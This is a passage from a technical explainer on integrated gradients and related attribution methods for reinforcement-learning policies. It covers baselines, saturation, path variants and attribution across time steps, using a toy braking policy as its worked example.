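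Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is unique under other sets of axioms, one of which concerns how to divide credit for a product. Suppose F = x1^100 · x2, the baseline is zero and both features equal 2. Shapley–Shubik splits the output equally between the features, while IG gives x1 a share of 100/101 because x1 makes up 100 of the 101 factors. Someone who finds this fairer has a reason to prefer IG, but a fair division of credit doesn't obviously explain why a car braked. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

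### Computing the scores

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so programs approximate it with a sum over m points on the line:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

1. Choose the output F, the baseline x' and the number of steps m.
2. Create the m inputs on the line.
3. Run the network on all of them, usually in batches, and backpropagate F to get m gradients.
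4. Average the gradients for each feature, and multiply by the feature's distance from the baseline.
5. Add up the scores and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x'). If the gap is too large, increase m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of its target, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) used 500 steps for an image classifier and suggests judging the gap between the sum and its target against the size of the output.

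On the braking policy's logit, integrated gradients with a single step and baseline (0, 0) equals gradient times input, and its scores add up to 1 instead of the required 7. Ten steps give scores of (5.4, 1), and twenty give (5.94, 1). The remaining error comes from the kink, which lies between two of the sampled points.

The check can miss errors in different features that cancel in the sum. The gap is also hard to judge as a percentage when the action is about as likely at the baseline as at the input, because the target sum is then close to zero even if individual features have large scores of opposite sign. Policies also require more computation as the number of explained actions grows. With 50 steps on the line, explaining one action at each of 1,000 time steps takes 50,000 gradients.

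### What the baseline asks

An unsuitable baseline also passes the check, since completeness holds for any x'. Changing the baseline changes the comparison, and with it the scores. These are the scores for the probability of braking at (0.9, 0.5):

| Baseline | Situation | Proximity | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Clear road, stationary | 0.846 | 0.088 | 0.935 |
| (0, 0.5) | Clear road, same speed | 0.863 | 0 | 0.863 |
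| (0.6, 0) | Near obstacle, stationary | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Middle of both ranges | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline (0.6, 0), proximity gets a score of exactly zero. The obstacle in the baseline is already past the cap, so bringing it closer makes no difference anywhere on the line. The scores now compare the car with a stationary car near an obstacle, instead of with a car on a clear road, which would not brake. The car is slightly more likely to brake than the stationary one, and only speed accounts for the difference. The last row shows that even a harmless-looking midpoint baseline can make every score zero.

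Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. The baseline must contain no signal because an attacker can push a classifier's score for "elephant" to zero with tiny changes that leave the picture full of signal. A black image usually meets both conditions for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

A policy's action probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all be near zero. With four actions, at least one has a probability of 0.25 or more at any baseline. The policy may also still prefer one action in a state without signal. For example, the braking policy strongly favours "go" on a clear road with the car at rest, but is undecided at (0.25, 0), where an obstacle is in sight.

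### Black, blurred and averaged frames

A black frame is a common baseline for agents that take images as input. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024), for example, uses one to explain a policy with several cameras. But with this baseline, IG gives black pixels a score of zero whatever their role, as gradient times input does. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

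Using a blurred copy of the actual frame as the baseline avoids a fixed colour and removes small objects such as a ball. But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that blurring favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes. The inside of a large uniform object therefore gets little attribution. Random noise has neither bias, but some of its pixels will match the actual frame by chance and score close to zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also points out that a frame of noise is no more like the frames the network was trained on than a black one is.

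Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained agents to control simulated robot arms from camera images. IG produced maps with artefacts when the baseline was black, and an average of frames from many trajectories worked better. They also tried a perturbation method that blurs one patch of the image at a time, but some agents mistook the blurred patch for the target. Replacing the patch with the same part of the average frame helped. Blurred baselines for IG may be risky for the same reason, since an agent may treat a blur as an object. The researchers compared the maps by eye and preferred the perturbation method to IG overall.

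An average frame works well as a baseline for a fixed camera, where it shows roughly the empty scene. In other settings, the mean may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied IG to the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose state circles around one of two lobes and occasionally switches to the other. With the mean state as the baseline, all the variables had low scores near the centre, where every state is close to the mean. Similarly, if a driving policy's average observation has the car in the middle of the lane, the car's position scores zero whenever it is in the middle, even if that position is why the policy holds the wheel straight.

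### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of averaging the observations to get one baseline, it is possible to use many baselines and average the scores. Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, does this with baselines drawn from a distribution D:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x'_i) · ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i], with x' drawn from D and α drawn evenly from 0 to 1

A program can draw a new baseline and a new α for each gradient, so 200 samples take no more compute than IG with 200 steps. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness holds in an adapted form, in which the scores sum to F(x) minus the average of F over the baselines.

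Suppose the braking policy's baselines are spread evenly over all values of both features. Then expected gradients for the logit are (1.5, 0), whereas the single average baseline (0.5, 0.5) gives (0, 0). Proximity gets credit because, at the baselines, the capped term averages a quarter of its range below its cap. Speed can score zero even when a policy uses it, and does here because the car's speed of 0.5 is typical. Half the baselines are slower and half are faster, so their contributions cancel.

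For a policy, the obvious distribution of baselines is the observations that the agent recorded while acting, but these depend on how the agent behaves. A reckless driving policy gets close to obstacles more often than a cautious one, so their baselines would differ, and their scores could differ even where the policies agree. A fair comparison needs the same set of observations for both.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises expected gradients for counting all baselines equally, regardless of their relevance to the input, and proposes weighting them. *FRInGe* (2026) lists averaging over baselines among several ways to make the scores depend less on any single baseline. Averaging does reduce that dependence, but someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines or their weights.

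When the viewer has a particular alternative in mind, that alternative makes a more sensible baseline. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, trained a generator to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, checked that the classifier accepted the change, and ran IG between the two. The scores concentrate on what distinguishes the classes, since the rest of the picture stays mostly the same. Making such a pair of images is easier with a simulated agent, because the simulator can redraw the same street without the pedestrian.

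### State vectors in which zero means something

Many policies receive a short list of measurements instead of an image, and software often uses the zero vector as the default baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the danger of this default with a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero is fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for "no information". If a patient did have that level, integrated gradients would attribute none of the model's prediction of high risk to it.

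In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft, coordinates are measured relative to the landing pad. The zero vector therefore describes a craft that is upright and motionless at the pad, which is almost exactly the agent's goal. IG with this baseline explains the difference between the current thrust and the thrust at the goal. This comparison can be useful, but when the craft is directly above the pad, its horizontal position gets a score of zero, even though that position may be why it isn't steering sideways.

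An online demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, lets users explain a Lunar Lander agent with either the zero vector or a running average as the baseline. It then passes the scores through a softmax so that they look like probabilities. The resulting scores are easier to plot, but they no longer satisfy completeness and their signs are hidden. A feature that strongly opposed the action gets a score near zero, lower than the score of a feature that had no effect.

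Training code for control tasks often subtracts each feature's running mean before the network receives it. The zero vector is then the average observation, and a user who takes it to mean "nothing there" will misread the scores. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests references with a clear meaning, such as the usual state for the time of year or another forecast. For a robot, the equivalent would be its normal operating state.

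### Inputs that the policy never meets

Sundararajan and colleagues object to Shapley–Shubik partly because it runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. The straight-line path used by integrated gradients has the same problem. The path from a black frame to a frame of Pong passes through dimmed frames that the game never draws. The path between two real frames with the ball in different places passes through frames with two faint balls, never one with a single ball halfway. In Lunar Lander, the path can pass through states in which a leg is 40% in contact with the ground.

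These odd inputs can supply most of the score. In the image classifier that Sundararajan and colleagues studied in 2016, the output for most images had levelled off by 20% of full brightness, so the gradients that mattered came from very dark pictures. They defended using such inputs to probe all the internal workings of the network. This is reasonable for studying the network as a mathematical function, but less so for studying an agent's behaviour, because training puts little constraint on what the policy does with observations that never occur, a point Sarpong and Commey make about models in general.

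Changing the braking policy only at speeds the car never reaches can still change its IG scores. Suppose the car only drives on a motorway, where its speed never falls below 0.2, and the speed term changes from 2·x2 to 12·x2 − 2 below that speed. The two terms are equal at 0.2, so the logit has no jump, and both policies always give the same probabilities on the motorway. But the line from (0, 0) passes through speeds below 0.2, where the new slope is six times as steep, so speed's IG score for the logit rises from 1 to 3. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only networks that agree on every possible input.

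Choosing a baseline from recorded observations removes the worst of the problem. With the baseline (0, 0.5), for instance, the speed stays at 0.5 all along the line and both policies get the same scores. But a recorded baseline doesn't guarantee a realistic path, as the two faint balls in Pong show. Other methods bend the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network's gradients to reduce noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes the shortest route under a measure of distance that depends on the network. Both papers contain proofs that their methods preserve symmetry, which is possible because the methods choose a new path for each network. Neither method ensures that the points on the path are observations an agent could have.

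Integrated gradients can also follow the path an agent took through its environment, which is certain to consist of real observations. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects to the zero baseline and the straight line because features change from step to step in an episode, and a line from the current state to the zero vector does not reflect those changes.

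## How does saturation distort these scores?

In the braking policy, the gradient gives proximity a score of zero because of saturation, even though removing the obstacle would make the car unlikely to brake. A policy can saturate at a unit inside the network or at the final softmax. Integrated gradients handles simple cases of both, but in large networks, the parts of its path where the output barely changes can make the scores very noisy.

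### Inside the network and at the softmax

Proximity affects the output only through a unit that has reached its cap, so proximity's score falls to zero. Using the logit instead of the probability doesn't help, because the logit itself has stopped changing.

The softmax flattens the output for a different reason, which is that a probability can't rise above 1. With two actions, the factor π(1 − π) falls from 0.25 when the policy is undecided to 0.018 when π = 0.982, and speed's score for the probability falls with it, from 0.5 to 0.035. Here the choice of output does matter:

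| Output | Factor on the logit gradient | At π(brake) = 0.5 | At π(brake) = 0.982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "brake" | π(1 − π) | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Log-probability of "brake" | 1 − π | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Log-probability of "go" | −π | −0.5 | −0.982 |

As the policy becomes certain, the log-probability of the chosen action flattens because it approaches its maximum of zero, while the log-probability of the rejected action keeps falling without limit as the logit rises.

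Sundararajan and colleagues found saturation throughout the image classifier they studied in 2016. They took thirty random photographs and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal level. The probability of the top class levelled off for all thirty, even when it ended well below 1, so the softmax can't be the only cause. The logits and the outputs of intermediate layers also levelled off.

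The gradients can be misleading. In one photograph, the network recognised a reflex camera with probability 0.994, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blackened those areas, the probability rose to 0.997.

They suggest that important features have large gradients early in training, and that these gradients shrink once the network has learned those features well. If this also holds for policies, a feature could fade from an agent's gradient maps because the agent has learned to rely on it. Comparing gradient maps from different stages of training could then be misleading.

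Using logits avoids the softmax factor, but Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs can produce networks whose probabilities near an input are identical and whose logit gradients are very different. One network's gradients might rank one feature far above another, and the other network's might reverse the order. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding the same quantity, which depended strongly on the units in one corner of a late layer, to every logit of an image classifier. The probabilities and their Grad-CAM maps stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM maps for the logits became badly distorted.

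*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a Grad-CAM map for a class's probability shrinks towards zero when every other class is improbable. Before the final ReLU, the map equals the class's probability times a sum over the other classes. Each term in the sum is the other class's probability times the difference between the explained class's logit map and the other class's logit map.

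Research on classifiers doesn't settle whether it is better to attribute logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for integrated gradients, but say that methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses networks with a planted trigger, instead found that path methods, which include integrated gradients, did better on logits and Grad-CAM's family on probabilities. For a policy, attributing the difference between two actions' logits avoids both problems, because anything added to every logit cancels and there is no softmax to flatten the result.

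### Confidence changes from step to step

An agent's confidence can change greatly within an episode, and its gradient scores for a probability change with it. Suppose the braking policy's car approaches an obstacle at a constant speed of 0.5. The last two columns show the gradients after dividing both by the larger one, as a program might do to give every frame a bright heatmap:

| Proximity | π(brake) | Gradient for proximity | Gradient for speed | Proximity, rescaled | Speed, rescaled |
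|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.17 | 0.510 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.832 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.968 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 1 |

In the first four rows, the logit's gradient is always (12, 2), but the raw scores for the probability more than double and then fall by seven eighths. They change only because the policy becomes less certain and then more certain. A reader of the raw heatmaps could wrongly conclude that the obstacle stops mattering just as the policy becomes more certain.

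Rescaling each frame hides these changes by keeping the scores constant until the cap. After the cap, it suddenly gives speed the maximum score, although speed's raw gradient is then at its lowest. Normalising maps is common; Beylier and colleagues, for instance, normalised the absolute values of their saliency maps. Using a single scale for the whole episode and plotting π beside the maps lets viewers distinguish a change in confidence from a change in what the policy responds to.

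The same factor affects sums over a trajectory. When the gradients of the chosen actions' log-probabilities are added up, each step counts in proportion to 1 − π in the two-action case, so steps at which the agent was sure of its choice almost disappear. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, sum such gradients for language models, treating each generated token as an action and weighting its gradient by an estimate of how much that choice improved the outcome. They also average the gradients along a path that scales the model's internal activations up from a baseline, because raw gradients capture only local sensitivity. The model is probably less certain of its tokens on much of that path, and if so, averaging would restore some of the credit for confident steps.

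Saturation is most extreme in a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest logit or Q-value. Its choice of a given action is a step function of the input, equal to 1 when that action wins and 0 when it loses. The slope is zero everywhere except where two actions tie, where it is undefined. Integrated gradients averages these slopes, so its scores are also zero. The output can therefore jump from 0 to 1 between baseline and input while the scores sum to 0, because completeness requires a continuous function. Explaining a greedy choice requires differentiating the quantities behind it, such as the difference between the two highest Q-values.

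Agents that sample their actions can come close to this extreme. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and lowering it makes the agent more predictable. At (0.9, 0.5), lowering the braking policy's temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the gradient of the braking probability with respect to speed from 0.035 to 0.0013, although the car brakes almost every time at both temperatures.

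### How noise enters the integral

Integrated gradients recovers the score for proximity because its path starts at a clear road, where the policy still responds to an obstacle. The path also passes through inputs where the action's probability is not close to 0 or 1, so the softmax doesn't eliminate the score when the output being explained is that probability.

Integrated gradients avoid saturation only if the path from the baseline to the input leaves the plateau. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example of a ReLU network where the baseline and the input both lie in the flat region, so every gradient on the line between them is zero. The same happens with the braking policy if the baseline has a near obstacle.

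A second problem arises because an output can be flat along the path while its individual slopes are large. The rate at which the output changes along the line is

dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

This sum can be close to zero because its terms cancel. Integrated gradients keeps a separate total for each feature, so the terms don't cancel in the individual scores.

Suppose the braking policy also receives the brightness of two neighbouring patches of road, p and q, and that training has left a useless term, 10·(p − q), in the logit. The patches almost always have the same brightness, so the term is almost always zero. If both are 0.8 now and 0 at the baseline, the term doesn't change the logit anywhere along the path. But the IG scores for p and q are 8 and −8, both larger in magnitude than the 6 for proximity. After proximity reaches its cap, the logit rises by only 0.44, while the scores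 for p and q change by 3.56 and −3.56. The scores still sum to 7, so the completeness check doesn't reveal the problem.

These scores describe the function correctly, since setting p alone to zero would lower the logit by 8. They are noise only in the sense that such a change rarely happens on the road.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* measured this mismatch in image classifiers. In one example, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there remained large. The paper attributes this to the path passing very close to inputs with much higher or lower scores, which makes the output steep in directions the path doesn't take. The gradients at these points tended to resemble each other, so the noise accumulated instead of averaging out.

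### Measurements on ImageNet networks

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much of the scores comes from the flat part of the path. They used 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and three standard networks. The output was the logit of the correct class, and the baseline was a uniform grey image, encoded as zero. For each image, they found the first point α* at which the logit had completed 90% of its rise from baseline to input, and cut the path there:

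steep part_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀^α* ∂F/∂x_i dα

flat part_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫_α*^1 ∂F/∂x_i dα

Adding the two gives the ordinary IG score. By completeness, the scores from the steep part sum to 90% of the total change in the logit, and those from the flat part to 10%. If the size of the scores followed the change in output, the flat part would be a minor correction. It turned out to be the larger part:

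| Network | Flat share of the path | Size of flat part ÷ size of steep part | Similarity of full map to steep part | Similarity of full map to flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Size here means the square root of the sum of squared scores. Similarity is the cosine between two maps, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The gradients on the flat part are smaller than those on the steep part, but there are more of them. The maps from the two parts also differ, with a cosine of only 0.26 in Inception-v3. Even when Miglani and colleagues moved the cut to 99% of the rise, the flat part's map in Inception-v3 was still 1.57 times the size of the steep part's, though in VGG-19 the flat part's map was now the smaller of the two.

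Size alone doesn't show that the flat part is wrong, so they compared how well each set of scores ranked the pixels. They replaced pixels with the baseline's grey, first from highest score to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means the ranking better separates influential pixels from unimportant ones. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the steep part alone, 0.249 with ordinary IG and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The order was the same for the other two networks. The steep part's map also changed less when they added slight noise to the image.

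Miglani and colleagues therefore propose Split IG, which uses only the steep part. It outperforms ordinary IG in the pixel test by a consistent but moderate 11% to 17%. As in other pixel-removal tests, the altered images look unlike the training data. The test also uses the same grey reference as the scores being tested. The flat part's ranking was still better than no ranking, which would give an area of about zero, so Split IG discards some information along with the noise.

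They used logits to keep the softmax out of the measurement. In the gradient of a class probability S, the gradient of the class's own logit is multiplied by S(1 − S). This factor is close to zero when the output levels off near 1, so the softmax suppresses noise from the flat part. The factor is largest at middling probabilities, so if the output levels off there, the softmax amplifies whatever the flat part contributes.

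In the braking policy without the two patches, only speed contributes after the cap. The softmax reduces speed's share of the total score from 14% to 9%, because the policy is nearly certain to brake by then. If the constant in the logit were −7 instead of −3, the scores for the logit would be the same, but the probability of braking would level off near 0.5, and speed's share of the score for that probability would be 29%.

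Policies may face the second situation more often than classifiers do. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, note that a well-trained image classifier usually gives the other classes probabilities close to zero, while an agent often has no clearly preferred action. When several actions are about equally good, we can't count on the softmax to keep gradients small along the flat part of the path.

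### Changing the path or the weights

Later methods either change the path or give its flat parts less weight. *Guided Integrated Gradients* changes the path. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest current slopes, for example the lowest 10%, towards their values in the actual image. It leaves pixels with steep slopes until later because their slopes may have shrunk by then. The scores still satisfy completeness because they are still integrals along a path. But each step depends on the one before, so a program can't compute the steps for one image in parallel.

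The paper includes a test that needs no human judgement about which pixels matter. A route that starts at one image, passes through two random images and returns to the first should give every pixel a score of zero, because each loop has a reverse with the opposite scores. Guided IG's squared error over 10,000 loops was between a fifth and just over a quarter of ordinary IG's.

Guided IG also matched human annotations of objects better than ordinary IG did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.712 for one ImageNet network, against 0.655 for ordinary IG. On retina scans, however, it scored 0.619, against 0.833 for ordinary IG. The paper's remedy, forcing the path back to the straight line at 20 points, raised the score on the scans to 0.863. This suggests that the unrestricted path can pass through misleading regions.

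*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the straight line but multiplies each gradient by dF/dα, the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so a perfectly flat stretch gets a weight of zero. The program first finds where the logit rises and then puts most of its sample points there, which makes 50 points about as effective as 600 evenly spaced ones. On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, the method beat ordinary IG, Split IG and guided IG in all twelve comparisons. On one network, deleting pixels in order of their scores reduced the average probability over the test to 0.108, compared with 0.181 for ordinary IG and 0.148 for Split IG.

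With this weighting, the scores sum to the integral of (dF/dα)² by Walker and colleagues' formula, which is generally not F(x) − F(x'), although they state that their method keeps the axioms of IG. Doubling the output quadruples the scores. If the output falls along part of the path, the weight there is negative, so a feature that pushes the output down gets a positive contribution. An action's probability can easily rise and then fall along the path as a competing action becomes more probable.

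*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces both the baseline and the path. The method starts from the actual image and changes it step by step, bringing the network's internal representation of it closer to that of a reference image from another class. The final image becomes the baseline, and the route to it becomes the path. These steps follow directions in which the representation changes quickly, so the path leaves the plateau sooner than a straight line would.

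Zhuo and Ge's toy example is max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3, 3), with reference (0, 0). Ordinary IG gives x2 a score of zero because x1 is the larger term along the straight line from the reference to the input. The IG² path ends at (0, 1) and gives x2 some of the credit, which Zhuo and Ge find more intuitive. But setting x2 to zero while x1 stays at 3 doesn't change the output, so a score of zero is also sensible.

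In Zhuo and Ge's test on ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with annotated objects, against 0.536 for ordinary IG and 0.599 for guided IG. In classifying written questions, it led expected gradients by only 0.002 or less. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their search procedure comes from adversarial attacks, which alter an image to fool a network, but they argue that it stays close to realistic data.

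More recently, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide the change in the output at each step among the features, using positive weights that sum to 1:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

Here g_i is the slope of feature i, and τ is a temperature that sets how much more weight steep features get. Where F is flat, there is almost no change to divide among the features, so large slopes of opposite sign can't build up. The scores still sum to F(x) − F(x').

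Myana and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet. In tests that reveal or remove pixels, their method beat the best rival by only 0.44% on average. It improved agreement with object outlines by about 28% on average, and stability under small changes to the image by a factor of about 55. The stability figure needs care because two of the three stability measures ignore the size of the scores, so a method with tiny scores looks stable. On the third measure, which accounts for size, the improvement over the best rival ranges from 1.4-fold to about 13-fold. Stability also isn't evidence of accuracy, since a map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable.

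Guided IG did worse than ordinary IG in the pixel-removal test on all six of their networks, although Walker and colleagues had earlier found it better on all three of theirs. Such rankings evidently depend on the networks and on details of the test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an improvement with another path, which introduces an image's broad structure before its fine detail.

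The braking policy with the two brightness patches shows what each method does in a case small enough to calculate. These are the scores for the logit, with all features at zero in the baseline or reference:

| Method | Proximity | Speed | Patch p | Patch q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 6 | 1 | 8 | −8 | 7 |
| Split IG, cut at 90% | 5.77 | 0.53 | 4.27 | −4.27 | 6.3 |
| Guided IG | 6 | 1 | 8 | −8 | 7 |
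| Integrated decision gradients | 70.8 | 7 | 56 | −56 | 77.8 |
| IG² | 0 | 1 | 8 | −8 | 1 |
| Entropy-regularised IG, τ = 3 | 6.56 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 7 |

Guided IG makes no difference here because the slopes of the patches stay the same however long it delays changing them. IG² starts at the actual input, where proximity has a slope of exactly zero, so it never changes proximity. In a large network, a plateau usually has some slope left to follow, but this example shows that IG² depends on that slope.

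Split IG and integrated decision gradients lower the patches' scores relative to proximity's, but they also lower speed's. Speed makes part of its real contribution after proximity has reached its cap, and both methods treat that stretch as uninformative. Entropy-regularised IG removes nearly all the noise but gives speed a score near zero. It also gives p and q the same sign, although they push the logit in opposite directions. Whenever the output rises steadily along the path, this method makes every score positive, so it can't show which features count against an action. Its formula gives a small positive score even to a feature that the policy ignores.

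### Evidence from trained policies

All the measurements of flat paths and nearly all the tests of remedies above come from classifiers, mostly of images. No published test seems to separate the flat and steep parts of the path for a trained policy. Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to robot agents but didn't examine where along the path the scores arose. In experiments on games and simulated driving, Zuo and colleagues compared perturbation methods with methods that learn to produce maps, but didn't include plain gradients or IG.

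The closest observations give only indirect evidence about saturation. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper perturbation maps from logits than from probabilities on Atari agents, which is consistent with saturation at the softmax but doesn't show that saturation was the cause. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) found that the gradient maps of ordinary policies were noisy and sometimes looked much the same in different situations. Its remedy is to train a second policy to imitate the first, while shaping the second policy's gradients to resemble perturbation maps. The new gradient maps concentrated on the paddle and the ball, but they describe the second policy rather than the first, and the cause of the original noise remains unclear.

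Noisy plateaus could affect policies less than they affected the ImageNet networks. Myana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients become more like random noise as networks get deeper, and many policies are shallow. The Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues have four convolutional layers and one recurrent layer, while the classifier that Sundararajan and colleagues studied in 2016 has 22 layers. But a stack of video frames contains many neighbouring pixels with nearly equal values, like the two patches of road, so many large scores could cancel.

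This would be easy to check for a particular policy. Miglani and colleagues advise users of IG to plot the output and the size of the gradients along the path. A program that computes IG already has the gradients and can record the outputs in the same pass. For a policy, the plot should include the probabilities of the competing actions. If the chosen action is about as likely at the baseline as at the input, its probability has no clear rise to cut at 90%, so Split IG has no sensible place to divide the path.

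## How can importance be traced across time steps?

The heatmaps discussed so far score each part of the current observation by its importance to the current action. Suppose a child runs behind a parked van, and two seconds later a car slows beside the van. The camera no longer shows the child, so a heatmap of the current frame can't assign any importance to the earlier frames in which the child was visible. It also doesn't show whether slowing prevented an accident, or whether the car was near the van only because of an earlier turn. Researchers have extended attribution to cover earlier observations, the return, and the workings of the environment.

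### Earlier observations as inputs

A stack of frames covers only a few steps. A recurrent network can remember more, because it keeps a memory m_t that it computes from the previous memory and the new observation. If a program differentiates the output with respect to the current observation only, it treats the memory as a constant. To score an observation from k steps ago, it has to follow the memory back:

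∂z_t/∂x_{t−k} = ∂z_t/∂m_t · ∂m_t/∂m_{t−1} · … · ∂m_{t−k+1}/∂m_{t−k} · ∂m_{t−k}/∂x_{t−k}

Suppose the braking policy replaces the current proximity reading with a running average, equal to 0.8 times the previous average plus 0.2 times the new reading. Below the cap, the logit's slope with respect to the average is 12, so its slope is 2.4 with respect to the newest reading, 1.92 for the one before and 0.26 for the reading ten steps back. The slopes for all the readings add up to 12, so a heatmap of the current observation would show only a fifth of the policy's sensitivity to proximity. But each slope measures the effect of changing one reading while later readings stay fixed, which is unrealistic and is one motivation for causal models of past states.

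A transformer receives its whole history as a list of tokens, so one backward pass gives an attribution score for every remembered step. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) applied IG this way to an in-context reinforcement learner, a network that adapts to a new task from the experience in its input without changing its weights. They trained small transformers to find rewards in grids and branching mazes. Each memory token holds the state, action, next state and reward from one step of an exploratory walk. A final token, the query, gives the agent's current state, and the network scores the possible actions.

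Fang and Rajan tested whether the network plans a route when it chooses an action. If it does, memories of places between the current state and the goal should affect the choice. They attributed the score of the best action to the memory tokens in 50 mazes. Memories near the current state and near the goal had high attributions, and those in between had almost none. They checked this with an intervention that blocked the query token's attention to all memories of a chosen state, one layer at a time. The network still chose correctly without access to the intermediate states, so Fang and Rajan concluded that it does not plan a path at decision time.

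The low scores cover only the actions in the memories, because the baseline was the same context with the actions set to zero. A token in the branching mazes has 25 numbers, and four of them encode the action. The other 21 are the same in the input and the baseline, so IG gives them zero whatever their role. The attention test is also incomplete, because it blocks only the direct route from a memory to the query. Memories can still pass information to one another, and Fang and Rajan's account of the branching mazes depends on such exchanges. Their further tests suggest that the network links transitions backwards from the goal and marks the memories on the path from the maze's entrance to the goal. The last layer then needs only the memories that involve the current state. Deleting an intermediate transition from the context could therefore still change the action.

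### Actions, returns and predictions

Attribution over a longer history still explains an action, but the agent is trained to earn reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that explaining actions alone explains the neural network rather than the agent. In one of their examples, a car avoids an oncoming vehicle by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both moves earn the same reward, but an explanation of the exact number may highlight features that affect only the difference between them. In another, two agents move right in the same situation, one to catch the middle ball and the other to dodge the ball on the left. Yang and colleagues expect action-based methods to give both moves the same explanation.

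The first example is a fair criticism of gradients, which don't measure which differences in an action matter for the reward. The second is weaker, because two policies can agree on one frame and still respond differently when a ball moves slightly, in which case their gradients differ.

Yang and colleagues instead train a second network to mask parts of the frame while keeping the agent's reward the same. They can't train it by ordinary backpropagation, because the environment's reward function is unknown and not differentiable. They therefore treat masking as a reinforcement learning task, and they tested this approach on Atari games and a driving simulator.

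An explanation based on reward can in turn miss the reason for an action. Beechey and colleagues show this with numbers for their road-sign example. Every move costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction, whichever way the car turns, and 9 from the second. At the second junction, the sign points left with a distance of 2 miles, and turning right would take the car off the map and end the trip with a return of −1. For the car that can use either clue, the arrow and the distance always get equal Shapley values:

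| What the score explains | Each clue, first junction | Each clue, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimate of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

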